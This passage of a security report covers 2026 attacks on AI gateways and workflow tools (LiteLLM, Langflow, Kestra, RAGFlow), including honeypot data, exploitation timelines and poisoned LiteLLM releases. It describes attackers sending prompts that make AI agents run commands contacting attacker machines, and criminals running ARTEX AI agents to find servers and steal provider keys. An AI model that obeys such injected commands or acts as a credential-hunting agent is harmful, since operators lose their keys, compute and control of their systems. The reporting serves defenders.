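Wiz says that attackers exploited CVE-2026-59822 on its honeypots, and CISA has since added the flaw to the KEV catalog. Wiz's published example is a request for the gateway's list of models, sent with a one-character token. However, Wiz also says the flaw gives access only to MCP tools. The example is therefore good evidence that someone was looking for models, but that person may only have been testing whether the gateway required a login.

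The security research company STAR Labs found a second check that failed open. LiteLLM has a setting that keeps the gateway working when its database is unavailable. According to *Race Against The Patch* (2026), if this setting was on in version 1.82.3 and a database error occurred during the login check, the gateway gave the caller the administrator's identity. An operator might reasonably want known applications to keep running during a database fault, but that doesn't require making every caller an administrator.

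### Ordinary accounts with an administrator's powers

A gateway can identify its users correctly and still let them do too much. LiteLLM issues many limited virtual keys, so it has to check what each key holder is allowed to do as well as who they are. Several of its worst flaws of 2026 came from missing permission checks.

CVE-2026-42271 was a flaw in LiteLLM's feature for testing an MCP tool before saving it. As with Flowise, connecting to some of these tools means starting a program on the server. LiteLLM started whatever program the request named, with the gateway's own privileges. It required only a valid key and did not check the holder's role, according to CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-42271*, which reproduces the official description. A key meant for one low-budget application was so enough to take over the server. The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7. NVD's *CVE-2026-42271*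 (2026) lists the release notes and security advisory for the fix as references.

A flaw in Starlette, the open-source library LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, removed even the need for a key. Starlette did not properly validate the header that names the server a request is addressed to (CVE-2026-48710). Microsoft (2026) explains that in some configurations this weakened LiteLLM's login check enough for a stranger to reach the connection test. The combination let attackers run code remotely without an account. Wiz notes that outside researchers have linked this combination to Qilin, a ransomware group.

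CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check on the function that changes the LiteLLM gateway's settings, which let users with a read-only role use it. Zenity Labs reproduced the attack on its own LiteLLM server. Starting from a read-only account, the researchers read secret files, extracted provider keys and replaced the administrator's password, locking the administrator out.

Zenity's honeypots recorded attackers trying the file-reading part of this attack, but Zenity saw none of them use a low-privilege account, the only case in which the flaw helps. Someone who gets in with the default master key already has permission to change the settings. These attackers seem to have borrowed a published technique and relied on finding gateways with no key or a default one. A few also sent an exploit that works only on JavaScript programs, so it would fail against LiteLLM, which is written in Python.

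The security company Check Point described a related flaw, CVE-2026-59823, in October. Palmer (2026) reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that any account holder could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so expose the provider keys. Another company, Obsidian Security, combined three flaws to turn an ordinary user into an administrator and take over the server. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* identifies the first as CVE-2026-47101. LiteLLM lets users create their own keys and choose which functions each key can reach, but it did not stop them from choosing administrator-only functions.

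Sources disagree on which version fixed CVE-2026-35029. Zenity Labs gives 1.83.0 but found that the attack already failed on 1.81.0, while Palmer gives 1.83.9 for both flaws Check Point described. Either way, operators need 1.84.0 to fix the MCP login. Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were poisoned releases that collected credentials, as Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes.

### An exemption that covered too much in Kestra

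Kestra is an open-source orchestration framework that runs workflows on a schedule or in response to events. It requires a username and password, except for one configuration page that has to be public. Kestra should have checked for that page's exact address but checked only how the address ended, so a request to any function whose address ended in the same word skipped the login.

NVD's *CVE-2026-49869 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in Kestra that let a stranger create and run a workflow without credentials. Kestra workflows can include scripts by default, so the stranger could run code as root inside the container. Versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 fix the flaw.

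Root access inside a container does not normally extend to the host machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-53576*, which describes the same bypass under a second CVE number, adds that Kestra's official setup file connected the container to Docker, the program that manages all the containers on the machine. An intruder could use that connection to reach the host and its other containers.

Microsoft investigated a break-in at a Kestra server and has high confidence that it began with this flaw. The intruder used the connection to Docker to read the settings of other containers, where operators often keep passwords and keys, and then installed a cryptocurrency miner. Later they ran another script to collect data and stored the results in Kestra's database of workflow values.

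### RAGFlow and the theft of newly entered keys

RAGFlow lets a model consult an organisation's documents before it answers. To read complicated files, it can use an outside service, MinerU, which returns the extracted text in a ZIP archive. RAGFlow unpacked this archive without checking the file names inside it. NVD's *CVE-2026-24770 Detail* (2026) explains that a malicious archive could overwrite any file on the server, which could lead to remote code execution. This is the same kind of mistake as Langflow's path traversal flaw, except that the dangerous names come from the parsing service instead of directly from a user's upload. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-24770* lists deployments that use an external MinerU server as affected. The flaw was in version 0.23.1 and possibly earlier ones, and the maintainers have since fixed it.

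Intruders have stolen keys from RAGFlow, although no key theft appears in the official record. In a break-in that Microsoft investigated, the intruder altered the application to load extra code at startup. Whenever someone added or changed a model in the settings, this code copied the provider's name, the model's name and the API key, and sent them to the intruder. If the copying failed, the code hid the error from the user.

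Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder got in through the exposed RAGFlow application, but it could not tell which flaw they used, if any. It lists CVE-2026-24770 among several published flaws that could have allowed the attack.

Replacing the stolen key, the usual response to a theft, does not stop this method, because the operator types the new key into the same settings page, where the intruder's code can copy it. The operator has to rebuild the server from a clean copy before entering new keys.

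### What attackers did on Wiz's honeypots

The RAGFlow intruder clearly wanted model keys, and Microsoft found no miner on that server. Wiz's 90-day honeypot study shows more broadly what attackers are after. Its decoys covered LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise, LangChain, ChromaDB, Ollama and other products. Wiz also describes attacks on the chat interface Open WebUI and the workflow builder Node-RED.

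Much of the attackers' activity after getting in was ordinary cryptocurrency mining, which uses the victim's computing power and electricity to earn coins for the attacker. On the LiteLLM decoys, attackers used the connection test from CVE-2026-42271 to download and start a miner. Their program also replied as a genuine MCP tool would, so the test appeared to succeed. The program then deleted its own files while the miner kept running in memory. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, which an administrator might overlook.

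Some attackers exploited the AI agent instead of a flaw in the server. They sent messages designed to make the agent run a command that would contact a machine the attackers controlled. If the agent made contact, the attackers knew it could run commands and had obeyed. Successful sessions also ended with a miner. Wiz did not capture the wording of these messages, so it reconstructed it from the resulting commands and published examples.

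The evidence that attackers also wanted model keys comes mainly from the LiteLLM decoys. Intruders there knew where the running gateway kept its master key in memory and looked for LiteLLM's configuration files, whereas an ordinary thief on a Linux server looks for password files and administrators' login keys. On decoys with the example key, they also sent a short question asking the model its name.

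Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the key, use the model through the gateway or move on. That is plausible, since a key for an expensive model is worth more. But Wiz did not say how many attackers asked the question or how many went on to use a model. Its study shows that some attackers have tools written for LiteLLM and are interested in what is behind it, but not whether they are more common than those who only want to mine.

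### A gateway used for mining

In June 2026, the British security company Darktrace investigated a customer's server on Amazon's cloud. The server was named LiteLLM-Proxy and had permission to use models on Bedrock, according to Darktrace's account, which KBI.Media republished as *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*. On 12 June it downloaded a 3.42-megabyte file from another server that appeared to host cryptocurrency-mining software. Minutes later it began contacting a mining pool, a service that divides mining work among many computers. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the machine was soon offline.

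Darktrace found no evidence that the intruder had used a flaw in LiteLLM. The machine accepted remote logins from anywhere on the internet, and Darktrace had seen many short connection attempts that looked like password guessing, but it could not confirm that any had succeeded. The file came from an address that Wiz also lists as the source of the miner used in attacks on its LiteLLM honeypot. The same people may therefore have carried out both attacks, and if so, they could have entered this machine through LiteLLM too. They could also have used several ways in, or shared the download server with others.

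BeyondTrust's security chief, Sean Malone, said in SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) that intrusions like this have been common on cloud servers since at least 2018. He thinks the gateway matters only because a routine break-in there gives the intruder access to so much else. Nothing in the case suggests the intruder chose this machine for its models or even knew about them.

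A day later, someone used another of the customer's accounts to try to list and call models on Bedrock, but failed. They had first tried a different command, which the account had not used for at least three months, from an internet address in Vietnam. The account's activity had mostly come from Amazon's own addresses. They also tried to create a new user. Darktrace could not link this activity to the mining.

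Darktrace also had no logs from inside the LiteLLM machine, so it could see the miner's network traffic but might not have detected a program reading credentials on the machine. The case is good evidence that the intruder mined cryptocurrency, but it is less reliable for showing that they did nothing else.

In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the intruder first collected the provider keys, the master key and the database password from the running gateway. They then prepared the server for mining and removed other criminals' miners from it. Afterwards they used the database password to copy the gateway's records of models and virtual keys. If an operator had only deleted the miner, the intruder would still have had working keys.

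## How soon published flaws are attacked

Attackers can read a maintainer's announcement of a flaw as soon as operators can. Security companies have several ways of measuring how soon attacks follow, and their figures are easy to confuse.

Reports usually lead with the time from a flaw's publication to the first recorded attack. This is an upper limit, because an earlier attack may have hit a server that nobody was watching. It also doesn't account for attackers who learn about a flaw before it is published. Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reports that the company's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October 2026, four days before its public disclosure. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

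The time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the KEV catalog is easier to check, since CISA dates every entry. But a long gap may mean that attackers were slow to exploit the flaw, or only that evidence of exploitation was slow to reach CISA.

For the operator, the most important interval runs from the first attack to when they install the fix. Few operators publish when they installed it, so researchers estimate the date from outside by counting servers that still run an old version. This interval leaves out some of the damage, because an update does not remove an intruder or cancel a key they have already copied.

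### Langflow's CVE-2026-33017, hour by hour

The best-documented fast case is the flaw that let visitors run their own code through Langflow's public workflows. Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software, set up vulnerable Langflow servers on several cloud platforms within hours of the advisory. The sequence below comes from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), with times in UTC:

- 17 March, 20:05: The advisory appears on GitHub.
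- 18 March, 16:04, just under 20 hours later: The first attempt arrives. Over the next 35 minutes, three more internet addresses send the same test, which runs a harmless command and reports back if it worked.
- Hours 21 to 24: Someone using their own scripts lists the server's files, reads its list of user accounts and tries to download a second program from a machine prepared in advance.
- 18 March, 20:55, shortly before hour 25: An attacker copies the server's environment variables, where Langflow operators often keep model API keys and database passwords.
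- Up to hour 30: The same attacker searches for databases and settings files and reads the secrets in them.

Sysdig found no exploit code for the flaw on GitHub when the attempts began. The first attempts seem to have used a popular scanning tool, but the tool's official collection had no test for this flaw, so someone had probably written one privately. Sysdig concludes that the advisory contained enough detail to build an exploit.

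The decoys recorded attempts from six addresses in 48 hours, but there were probably fewer than six attackers. Sysdig thinks the four addresses that sent the same test probably belonged to one person. The other two sent data to the same collection server, so they may also have belonged to a single person or group. Perhaps two attackers, then, had a working exploit within about a day. The records don't show whether others tried the flaw before the decoys were running, or how many real servers attackers broke into.

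An operator who read the advisory on the first evening could restrict access to the server or turn off public workflows, but could not install a finished release with the fix, because version 1.9.0 had not yet come out. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install patches at about 20 days, which would have been far too slow here even if a fixed release had existed.

CISA added the flaw to its catalog on 25 March, eight days after the advisory, and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it. An agency that waited until the deadline would have left its server open to attack for three weeks after the first recorded attempt.

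### Flaws that went weeks or months without a recorded attack

Attackers took much longer to target CVE-2026-0768, one of the flaws in Langflow's code checker. The Zero Day Initiative published it on 9 January 2026. GCVE (2026), a European database of software flaws, reproduces a CISA assessment from two weeks later that found no exploitation. GCVE dates the first known attack to 29 August, 232 days after publication. SecurityWeek reports that decoys run by VulnCheck in Britain had recorded more than 360 attempts by the following Monday, mainly from Russia. Holm Security reports that the attempts came from roughly 20 addresses. Like the attackers in March, these attackers wanted environment variables and secret keys.

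The delay may be partly due to labelling, because so many CVE numbers cover the code checker that a researcher could file a similar request under any of several flaws. Attackers also had little need for a new way in while CVE-2025-3248, which exposed the same feature, still worked on old servers.

A first attack can go unnoticed even on a decoy, as happened with another Langflow flaw. Tenable published CVE-2026-5027, the path traversal flaw in file uploads, in late March. The Stack quotes a VulnCheck researcher who said on 9 June that attackers had used it to write what looked like test files. But a later account by Reiter and colleagues describes an intruder who used the same flaw to enter one of VulnCheck's decoys on 20 May. VulnCheck investigated that machine on 8 June, 19 days after the intrusion, and added the flaw to its own catalog of exploited flaws the same day.

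That decoy, which VulnCheck had put online eight days before the intruder arrived, ran an old version of Langflow with auto-login turned on. The intruder waited another ten days before running a program to collect credentials, which finished in about 20 seconds. An operator who noticed the break-in during those ten days might still have protected the keys.

A second intruder entered another decoy on 22 April 2026 through the Langflow flaw CVE-2025-3248, a year after VulnCheck first listed it as exploited. The intruder returned several times over the next two months. They began mining cryptocurrency on 29 May, turned off the server's audit log on 10 June and used a different Langflow flaw on 23 June. Updating Langflow in early May would have closed the original flaw but might not have removed the intruder.

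Attackers can keep using old flaws because many servers remain unpatched. VulnCheck could still see hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet when Reiter and colleagues wrote their account. n8n fixed CVE-2025-68613, the first of its recent sandbox escapes, in December 2025, but about 24,700 n8n servers reachable from the internet still lacked the fix in February 2026. CISA listed the flaw as exploited in March.

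That count overstates the immediate danger, because the n8n flaw requires an account. This also helps explain why the n8n case has no clear first attack date. An attacker who has stolen an employee's password uses it on that employee's server, so a security company's decoy does not record the attack. Wiz does not name n8n among the products its decoys imitate.

Langflow released a fix for CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), an alert published on 29 May. CrowdSec, which pools attack data from a network of servers, saw exploitation from 23 January 2026. An attacker exploits the flaw by luring a logged-in user to a malicious page, which makes the user's own browser send the harmful request. This makes exploitation difficult to measure, because the addresses CrowdSec recorded belonged to the tricked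 users. CrowdSec could not fully confirm the scale of the campaign.

The table lists these cases and three LiteLLM flaws in the KEV catalog. A dash means the sources give no date.

| Flaw | Public | First recorded attack | Gap | KEV listing and federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 20 hours | 25 March 2026, due 8 April |
| Langflow CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | 23 January 2026 | 3 to 8 weeks | 21 May 2026 |
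| Langflow CVE-2026-5027 | Late March 2026 | 20 May 2026 | About 8 weeks | Not listed by August 2026 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-0768 | 9 January 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 232 days | Not listed by 1 September 2026 |
| n8n CVE-2025-68613 | December 2025 | — | — | March 2026 |
| LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 | — | — | — | Listed, due 11 May 2026 |
| LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 | By 8 May 2026 | — | — | 8 June 2026, due 22 June |
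| LiteLLM CVE-2026-40217 | — | — | — | Listed by 24 November 2026 |

### How far CISA's catalog lags

VulnCheck's list of twelve exploited Langflow flaws includes the dates when VulnCheck and CISA added them to their catalogs. CISA had added only six, which it listed 0, 6, 11, 23, 118 and 157 days after VulnCheck, a median of 17 days. VulnCheck sells this information and benefits from being early, but CrowdSec's data support its date for CVE-2025-34291, the flaw with the 118-day gap. CrowdSec also saw attacks on that flaw in January, and CISA did not list it until late May. An operator who waits for CISA to list a Langflow flaw before patching it may therefore wait for months after the first attacks.

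The LiteLLM dates are less clear. According to NIST, CISA listed CVE-2026-42271, the flaw in testing MCP tools, on 8 June. The official CVE record includes a CISA assessment dated 8 May that marks exploitation as active. If that mark was there from the start, CISA knew about attacks a month before it listed the flaw. But CISA updated its part of the record on 9 June and may have changed the mark then without changing the assessment's date.

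CVE-2026-42208 is a database command injection flaw in LiteLLM. An attacker tried to map the gateway's database, and Sysdig, quoted in Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, said the finding was notable for the attacker's speed and precision, "not a confirmed compromise". The third LiteLLM flaw in the table comes from Digital Matters' *LiteLLM Vulnerability CVE-2026-40217 Is Being Used for LLMjacking* (2026), which gives 1.83.10 as the fixed version. Digital Matters is a small technology blog, so its claim that attackers are using this flaw for LLMjacking needs better support.

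CISA gave agencies two weeks for CVE-2026-33017 in March and the same for CVE-2026-42271 in June, so these dates do not show that it has shortened its deadlines in general. Under its June directive, the deadline also depends on factors such as the server's exposure, and an exposed server may have less time than an internal one with the same flaw.

CISA's assessments of individual flaws already cover two more of those factors. CISA rates CVE-2026-0768 as easy to automate and CVE-2026-42271, the LiteLLM flaw, as not easy to automate, and says that both give an attacker total control. The automation rating for the LiteLLM flaw makes sense when that flaw is considered alone, since exploiting it requires a valid key. The rating fits less well on gateways where the Starlette flaw removes that requirement.

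### Whether attackers reach AI frameworks faster

Sysdig presents its 20-hour figure as part of a general trend. It cites data from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs, showing that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. These data end before nearly all the recorded attacks on Langflow, so they can't show whether attackers exploited flaws in AI frameworks sooner than flaws in other software in 2026.

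They may also exaggerate the trend. If the project groups flaws by year of publication, the recent years are missing their slowest cases, because those attacks have not happened yet. For example, VulnCheck first recorded CVE-2024-37014, a Langflow flaw, as exploited in August 2026. A median calculated at the end of 2024 would have left it out.

Attackers have targeted some flaws in other software at least as quickly. Amazon saw attempts to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, within hours of its disclosure on 3 December 2025. The PHP2Shell attempt came before disclosure. By comparison, 20 hours for Langflow is unremarkable. Sysdig lists several reasons why CVE-2026-33017 attracted attackers: it needed no login, a single request was enough, many servers were exposed, and those servers held valuable keys. The first three would apply to any popular web software.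 The keys give attackers an extra reason to choose AI frameworks, but these dates don't show that the keys make attacks come sooner.

The published cases are also a skewed sample. Security companies have more to write about when their decoys record an attack within a day than when a flaw goes unattacked for months. Their researchers choose which products to imitate, often after an advisory has suggested that attackers will be interested. An attempt on a decoy is also weaker evidence of harm than a break-in at a real company, such as the three that Microsoft investigated.

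A fair comparison of AI frameworks with other software would track every flaw published in a given period, including those nobody attacked, for the same length of time. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is only that operators may have less than a day before attacks begin if strangers can exploit a flaw on an internet-facing server. If no tested update is ready, they should restrict access first.

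### AI agents that search for keys

Attackers have also begun using AI agents to find vulnerable servers. ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI agents to carry out penetration tests, the simulated attacks that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, received requests from ARTEX agents that criminals were running.

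Some of the decoys posed as services that provide access to AI models. The criminals' agents used them as ordinary model providers, and so sent Amazon their instructions, working notes and findings. According to Amazon's account of 13 November, summarised in Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), the notes described work against "hundreds of targets". This evidence is unusually good because an ordinary honeypot records only attacks on itself.

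One campaign targeted AI software directly. Its agents searched for exposed LiteLLM, Dify, Langflow, RAGFlow and similar servers, took the provider keys stored there, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. The criminals then used stolen keys to pay for the models behind their own agents, as *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) also reports. The agents ranked a working key above a lead but below one with a measurable payoff, such as a spendable balance. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as having little value.

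The agents looked mostly for old or simple weaknesses, such as unfinished installations that anyone could claim, management pages without a login, and LiteLLM's example master key. Amazon also named two known flaws, CVE-2026-28797 in RAGFlow and CVE-2025-3248 in Langflow. Attackers had been exploiting the Langflow flaw since at least April 2025, about 18 months before this campaign. The agents therefore seem to have made it easier to search many servers for familiar mistakes. Amazon's findings do not show that they attacked new flaws sooner after publication.

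Amazon could say less about the victims. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that details of the impact are limited. The agents' own notes may also be wrong, because an agent can misjudge whether an attack worked.

Other figures measure how fast AI-driven attacks proceed once they have started. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) describes an agent whose attempted intrusion on an Amazon decoy took 12.7 minutes, with almost no human help. The FBI warned in November that some intruders using ARTEX had gained privileged access within three hours, according to *Criminals are using ARTEX AI agents to speed up cyberattacks, FBI warns* (Arntz, 2026). Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its incident-response arm Mandiant and published on 30 October, also describes highly automated intrusions with such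 tools. Faster attacks give operators less time to notice an intruder. The intruder on VulnCheck's decoy took ten days to collect credentials, and an AI agent is unlikely to take that long.

The attacks extend well beyond AI software. Campaigns since at least October have targeted organisations in several critical sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The FBI lists signs of an AI agent at work, such as quickly changing requests that fail and using newly discovered credentials.

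Boero reports that attempted attacks on AI systems recorded by MadPot grew by about 800% in six months. If Amazon added more decoys that imitate AI services, that could account for some of the growth.

GitHub has removed ARTEX, but people still run it. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The researchers counted internet addresses, so one user who moved between servers could appear several times, and some of the panels may belong to legitimate testers.

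## Poisoned releases of trusted packages

Installing updates promptly protects operators against published flaws, but when an update itself contains the attack, those who update fastest get it first. A thief who can publish under a maintainer's name doesn't need to search for vulnerable servers, because the servers download the malicious code themselves.

An open-source package usually reaches its users in five steps:

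1. Developers write the source code and keep it in a repository on a site such as GitHub.
2. An automated system, called a build pipeline, takes a copy of the code, tests it and scans it for known flaws.
3. The pipeline turns the code into a release. This may be a Python package or a ready-made container image.
4. The pipeline uploads the release to a public registry, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) or Docker Hub.
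5. Users' computers download it. They normally take the newest version, unless someone has "pinned" the package by naming the exact version to install.

In step 4, the registry checks whether the uploader has the right credential, not whether the code is safe. An attacker who steals that credential can skip the first three steps and upload their own package. The source code on GitHub stays clean, so an operator who reads it before updating will find nothing wrong.

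Users' own build pipelines are good targets because they install packages many times a day with nobody watching and often hold the credentials for deploying software to a company's servers. Many pipelines install LiteLLM only because another package needs it. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool that runs* reports that 2,337 PyPI packages depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them would have accepted the versions an attacker poisoned in March 2026. According to Wiz, LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments.

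### March 2026: LiteLLM and its security scanner

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that their build pipeline used to look for known flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that Trivy's compromise was under way by 19 March. A scanner that runs inside a build can often read the same secrets as the build, and the poisoned scanner gave the attackers LiteLLM's PyPI publishing credential. They then uploaded the two packages directly, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline.

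Snyk and others attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had also tampered with tools from the security company Checkmarx. Trend Micro describes a campaign that spanned five software distribution services and did not specifically target AI infrastructure. LiteLLM seems to have been compromised because it ran Trivy, though the keys it handles made it a valuable victim.

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the gateway's server program and ran when that part of LiteLLM loaded. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran even if nobody opened LiteLLM again. The code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Snyk adds that it installed a backdoor and could spread between machines managed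 by Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many computers.

The poisoned releases did not affect LiteLLM's official container image, because the image uses pinned versions of its components. The company's hosted service was also unaffected. Many gateway operators were therefore safe, but developers who used LiteLLM as a library in other programs were more exposed.

Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, which stopped new downloads. The software security company Sonatype, quoted in The Record's *Supply chain attack hits widely-used AI package, risks impacting thousands of companies*, says they were available for at least two hours. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. CryptoSlate reports 46,996 direct downloads in 46 minutes, so the total would be higher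 if either longer estimate is right.

LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC. PyPI had deleted the packages by then, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). An operator reviewing old records should use this longer window, since checking a few extra hours takes little work.

CISA added a related CVE to the KEV catalog on 26 March, according to SOCRadar, which sells threat monitoring. That was faster than for most of the Langflow flaws, but the poisoned packages had already been gone for two days. A listing can prompt operators to clean up after a poisoned release, but it usually comes too late to prevent installations.

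Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Nobody has publicly identified the attacker in the October case described below.

### How many organisations lost credentials in March

According to G DATA (2026), the names of the companies affected by the March attack became public only in August, when the security company CloudSEK published a report. CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte collection of stolen credentials that appeared the same month.

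CybelAngel puts the number of organisations at just over 2,000, while CloudSEK estimates more than 2,500. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports CloudSEK's estimate and a count of 2,488 business domains by Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each company counted. Stolen files rarely include their owner's name, so researchers have to infer it from clues such as email and web addresses. An affected company with three domains may count three times in one total and once in another. Researchers who leave out doubtful matches will also get a lower number.

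Reports of 434,000 affected build pipelines are more misleading. Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files, and SOCRadar also calls them files. A single pipeline could produce a new file each time it ran. There are also about nine times as many files as counted downloads, so either each infected computer produced several files or some files came from TeamPCP's other thefts, for instance through Trivy. The security company Corgea (2026) treats only the two malicious packages as directly confirmed and keeps these exposure figures separate.

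The files are still better evidence of harm than a download count, because each one suggests that malicious code ran somewhere and sent data out. They don't show whether anyone used the credentials. An organisation that replaced all its keys in March may have lost very little, while one that first heard of the theft in August left its keys usable for five months.

### October 2026: the key that nobody revoked

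LiteLLM's second poisoned release began with the company's own mistake. The order of events below follows Wang, whose account the maintainers treat as the definitive one:

1. **27 May:** A file with the Agent Platform's master key goes into a public repository. Staff overwrite the file and note that the exposed keys need revoking, but miss the master key.
2. **10 October, 136 days later:** An intruder uses the key to enter the platform and takes the organisation owner's GitHub token. The platform needed a token only so that its agents could propose code changes, but this one gave full control of every repository.
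3. **After the break-in:** The intruder adds automated jobs to internal repositories. These jobs send out any secrets that the build system makes available to them, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.
4. **The attack on the release process:** The intruder tries to make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious copy. They can't get the approvals this change needs, so they use the owner's token to disable the restrictions and make the change anyway.
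5. **21 October, about 11:40 UTC:** The intruder starts a release with one stolen token and approves it with another. LiteLLM's pipeline builds, signs and publishes version 1.107.0.
6. **Shortly before 13:00:** Staff notice the release. New downloads from PyPI stop at 13:23. The container images stay up until 14:20, because it is early morning in California and staff have to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

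The first step was the easiest to get right, because staff already knew that the keys needed revoking.

### Why two approvals did not stop the release

After March, LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their pipeline to prevent a repeat. They moved testing and publishing into separate repositories and adopted Trusted Publishing, under which PyPI accepts uploads from a named build pipeline instead of relying on a stored credential. They also made container version labels permanent, so nobody could replace an old image with a malicious one under the same version number.

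These changes blocked the March method by removing the stored publishing credential that a poisoned scanner could steal. But in October the intruder controlled the pipeline itself, so PyPI received an upload with a valid signature from the source it was configured to trust. A signature shows which pipeline produced a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but it can't show that the code was safe. Permanent version labels didn't help either, because 1.107.0 was a new version.

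Releases also needed two approvals. Normally an authorised engineer started a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approved it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release between them. GitHub can check that two accounts took part but not that they belong to different people, and the intruder had tokens for three accounts.

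Wang doubts that the office device would have prevented the attack, because an intruder with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule. That change might have drawn attention, and Wang thinks the intruder used separate tokens to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit logs. But a second conspicuous entry might also have gone unnoticed, since the intruder had already disabled the restrictions on the release repository and staff noticed the attack only after the malicious version had been public for more than an hour.

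In its first report that day, LiteLLM (2026) wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later account suggests these controls were less independent than they looked, because one person's token could disable several of them. LiteLLM has marked parts of the first report as inaccurate or incomplete and left it online as a record.

Once staff suspected that GitHub accounts had been stolen, they removed every account from the organisation except one they were sure was safe. They then began revoking all tokens for internal systems and suppliers. They also replaced the key that signs container images, and in November they stopped using a stored signing key.

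### What the October release stole

Like version 1.82.8 in March, the October release ran its malicious code every time Python started. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* notes that this happened even if the program never loaded LiteLLM. Running an unrelated Python script on a developer's laptop was therefore enough to trigger the code.

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises an analysis by the security company SafeDep of the malware in that release. The malware collected cloud credentials, secrets from build pipelines, passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI programming tools. On cloud servers it also requested the server's own permissions. If the computer ran a LiteLLM gateway, the malware took the provider keys from the gateway's database, so the attacker did not have to find the gateway first.

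It also reached operators whom the March attack had not affected. For more than two and a half hours, the labels for LiteLLM's latest and "stable" container images pointed to infected ones. Operators who used the stable label out of caution got the malware if they updated during that time. Customers using LiteLLM's separate enterprise release were not affected.

According to Martin, Wiz reports that someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the malicious package first appeared, to see which AI models each account could use. That was less than three hours after PyPI stopped new downloads. Replacing the keys the next morning would have been too late for operators whose keys were among the first tested.

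In *AI Autopsy*, also from Wiz, Williams (2026) reports that attackers in the March campaign took as little as 24 hours to start checking stolen secrets. The two figures don't prove that thieves have become faster in general, because each describes one campaign and Wiz appears to have measured from the theft in March but from the upload in October. The October tests do show that these thieves wanted access to models as well as ordinary cloud servers. Wiz says the pattern matches LLMjacking, but checking which models an account can use stops short of running up a bill on it.

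### Downloads and victims

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October package. Martin writes that the attack "is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", but the download count can't establish that. The total includes repeat downloads by automated builds and downloads by security researchers and registry mirrors. A download also does no harm if the program never runs or can't reach the internet.

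The download count can also be too low. A company might download the package once, build it into its own container image and start that image on a hundred servers. If the count covers only PyPI, it may also leave out anyone who got the malware through LiteLLM's container images.

LiteLLM is usually downloaded from PyPI 92.2 million times a month. At that rate, PyPI would deliver about 220,000 copies, across all versions, in the hour and three-quarters that the malicious version, 1.107.0, was available. If traffic was normal that day, less than a quarter of the downloads were of that version. Most of the others probably went to systems that had pinned an older one.

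No organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in linked to the October release when Martin wrote on 26 October. That is weak evidence that there were few victims, because companies often don't know how a thief got a credential, and many have no duty to tell the public. The March attack looked similar at first, and researchers took about five months to match stolen files to more than 2,000 organisations.

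### Microsoft's agent framework and other developers' tools

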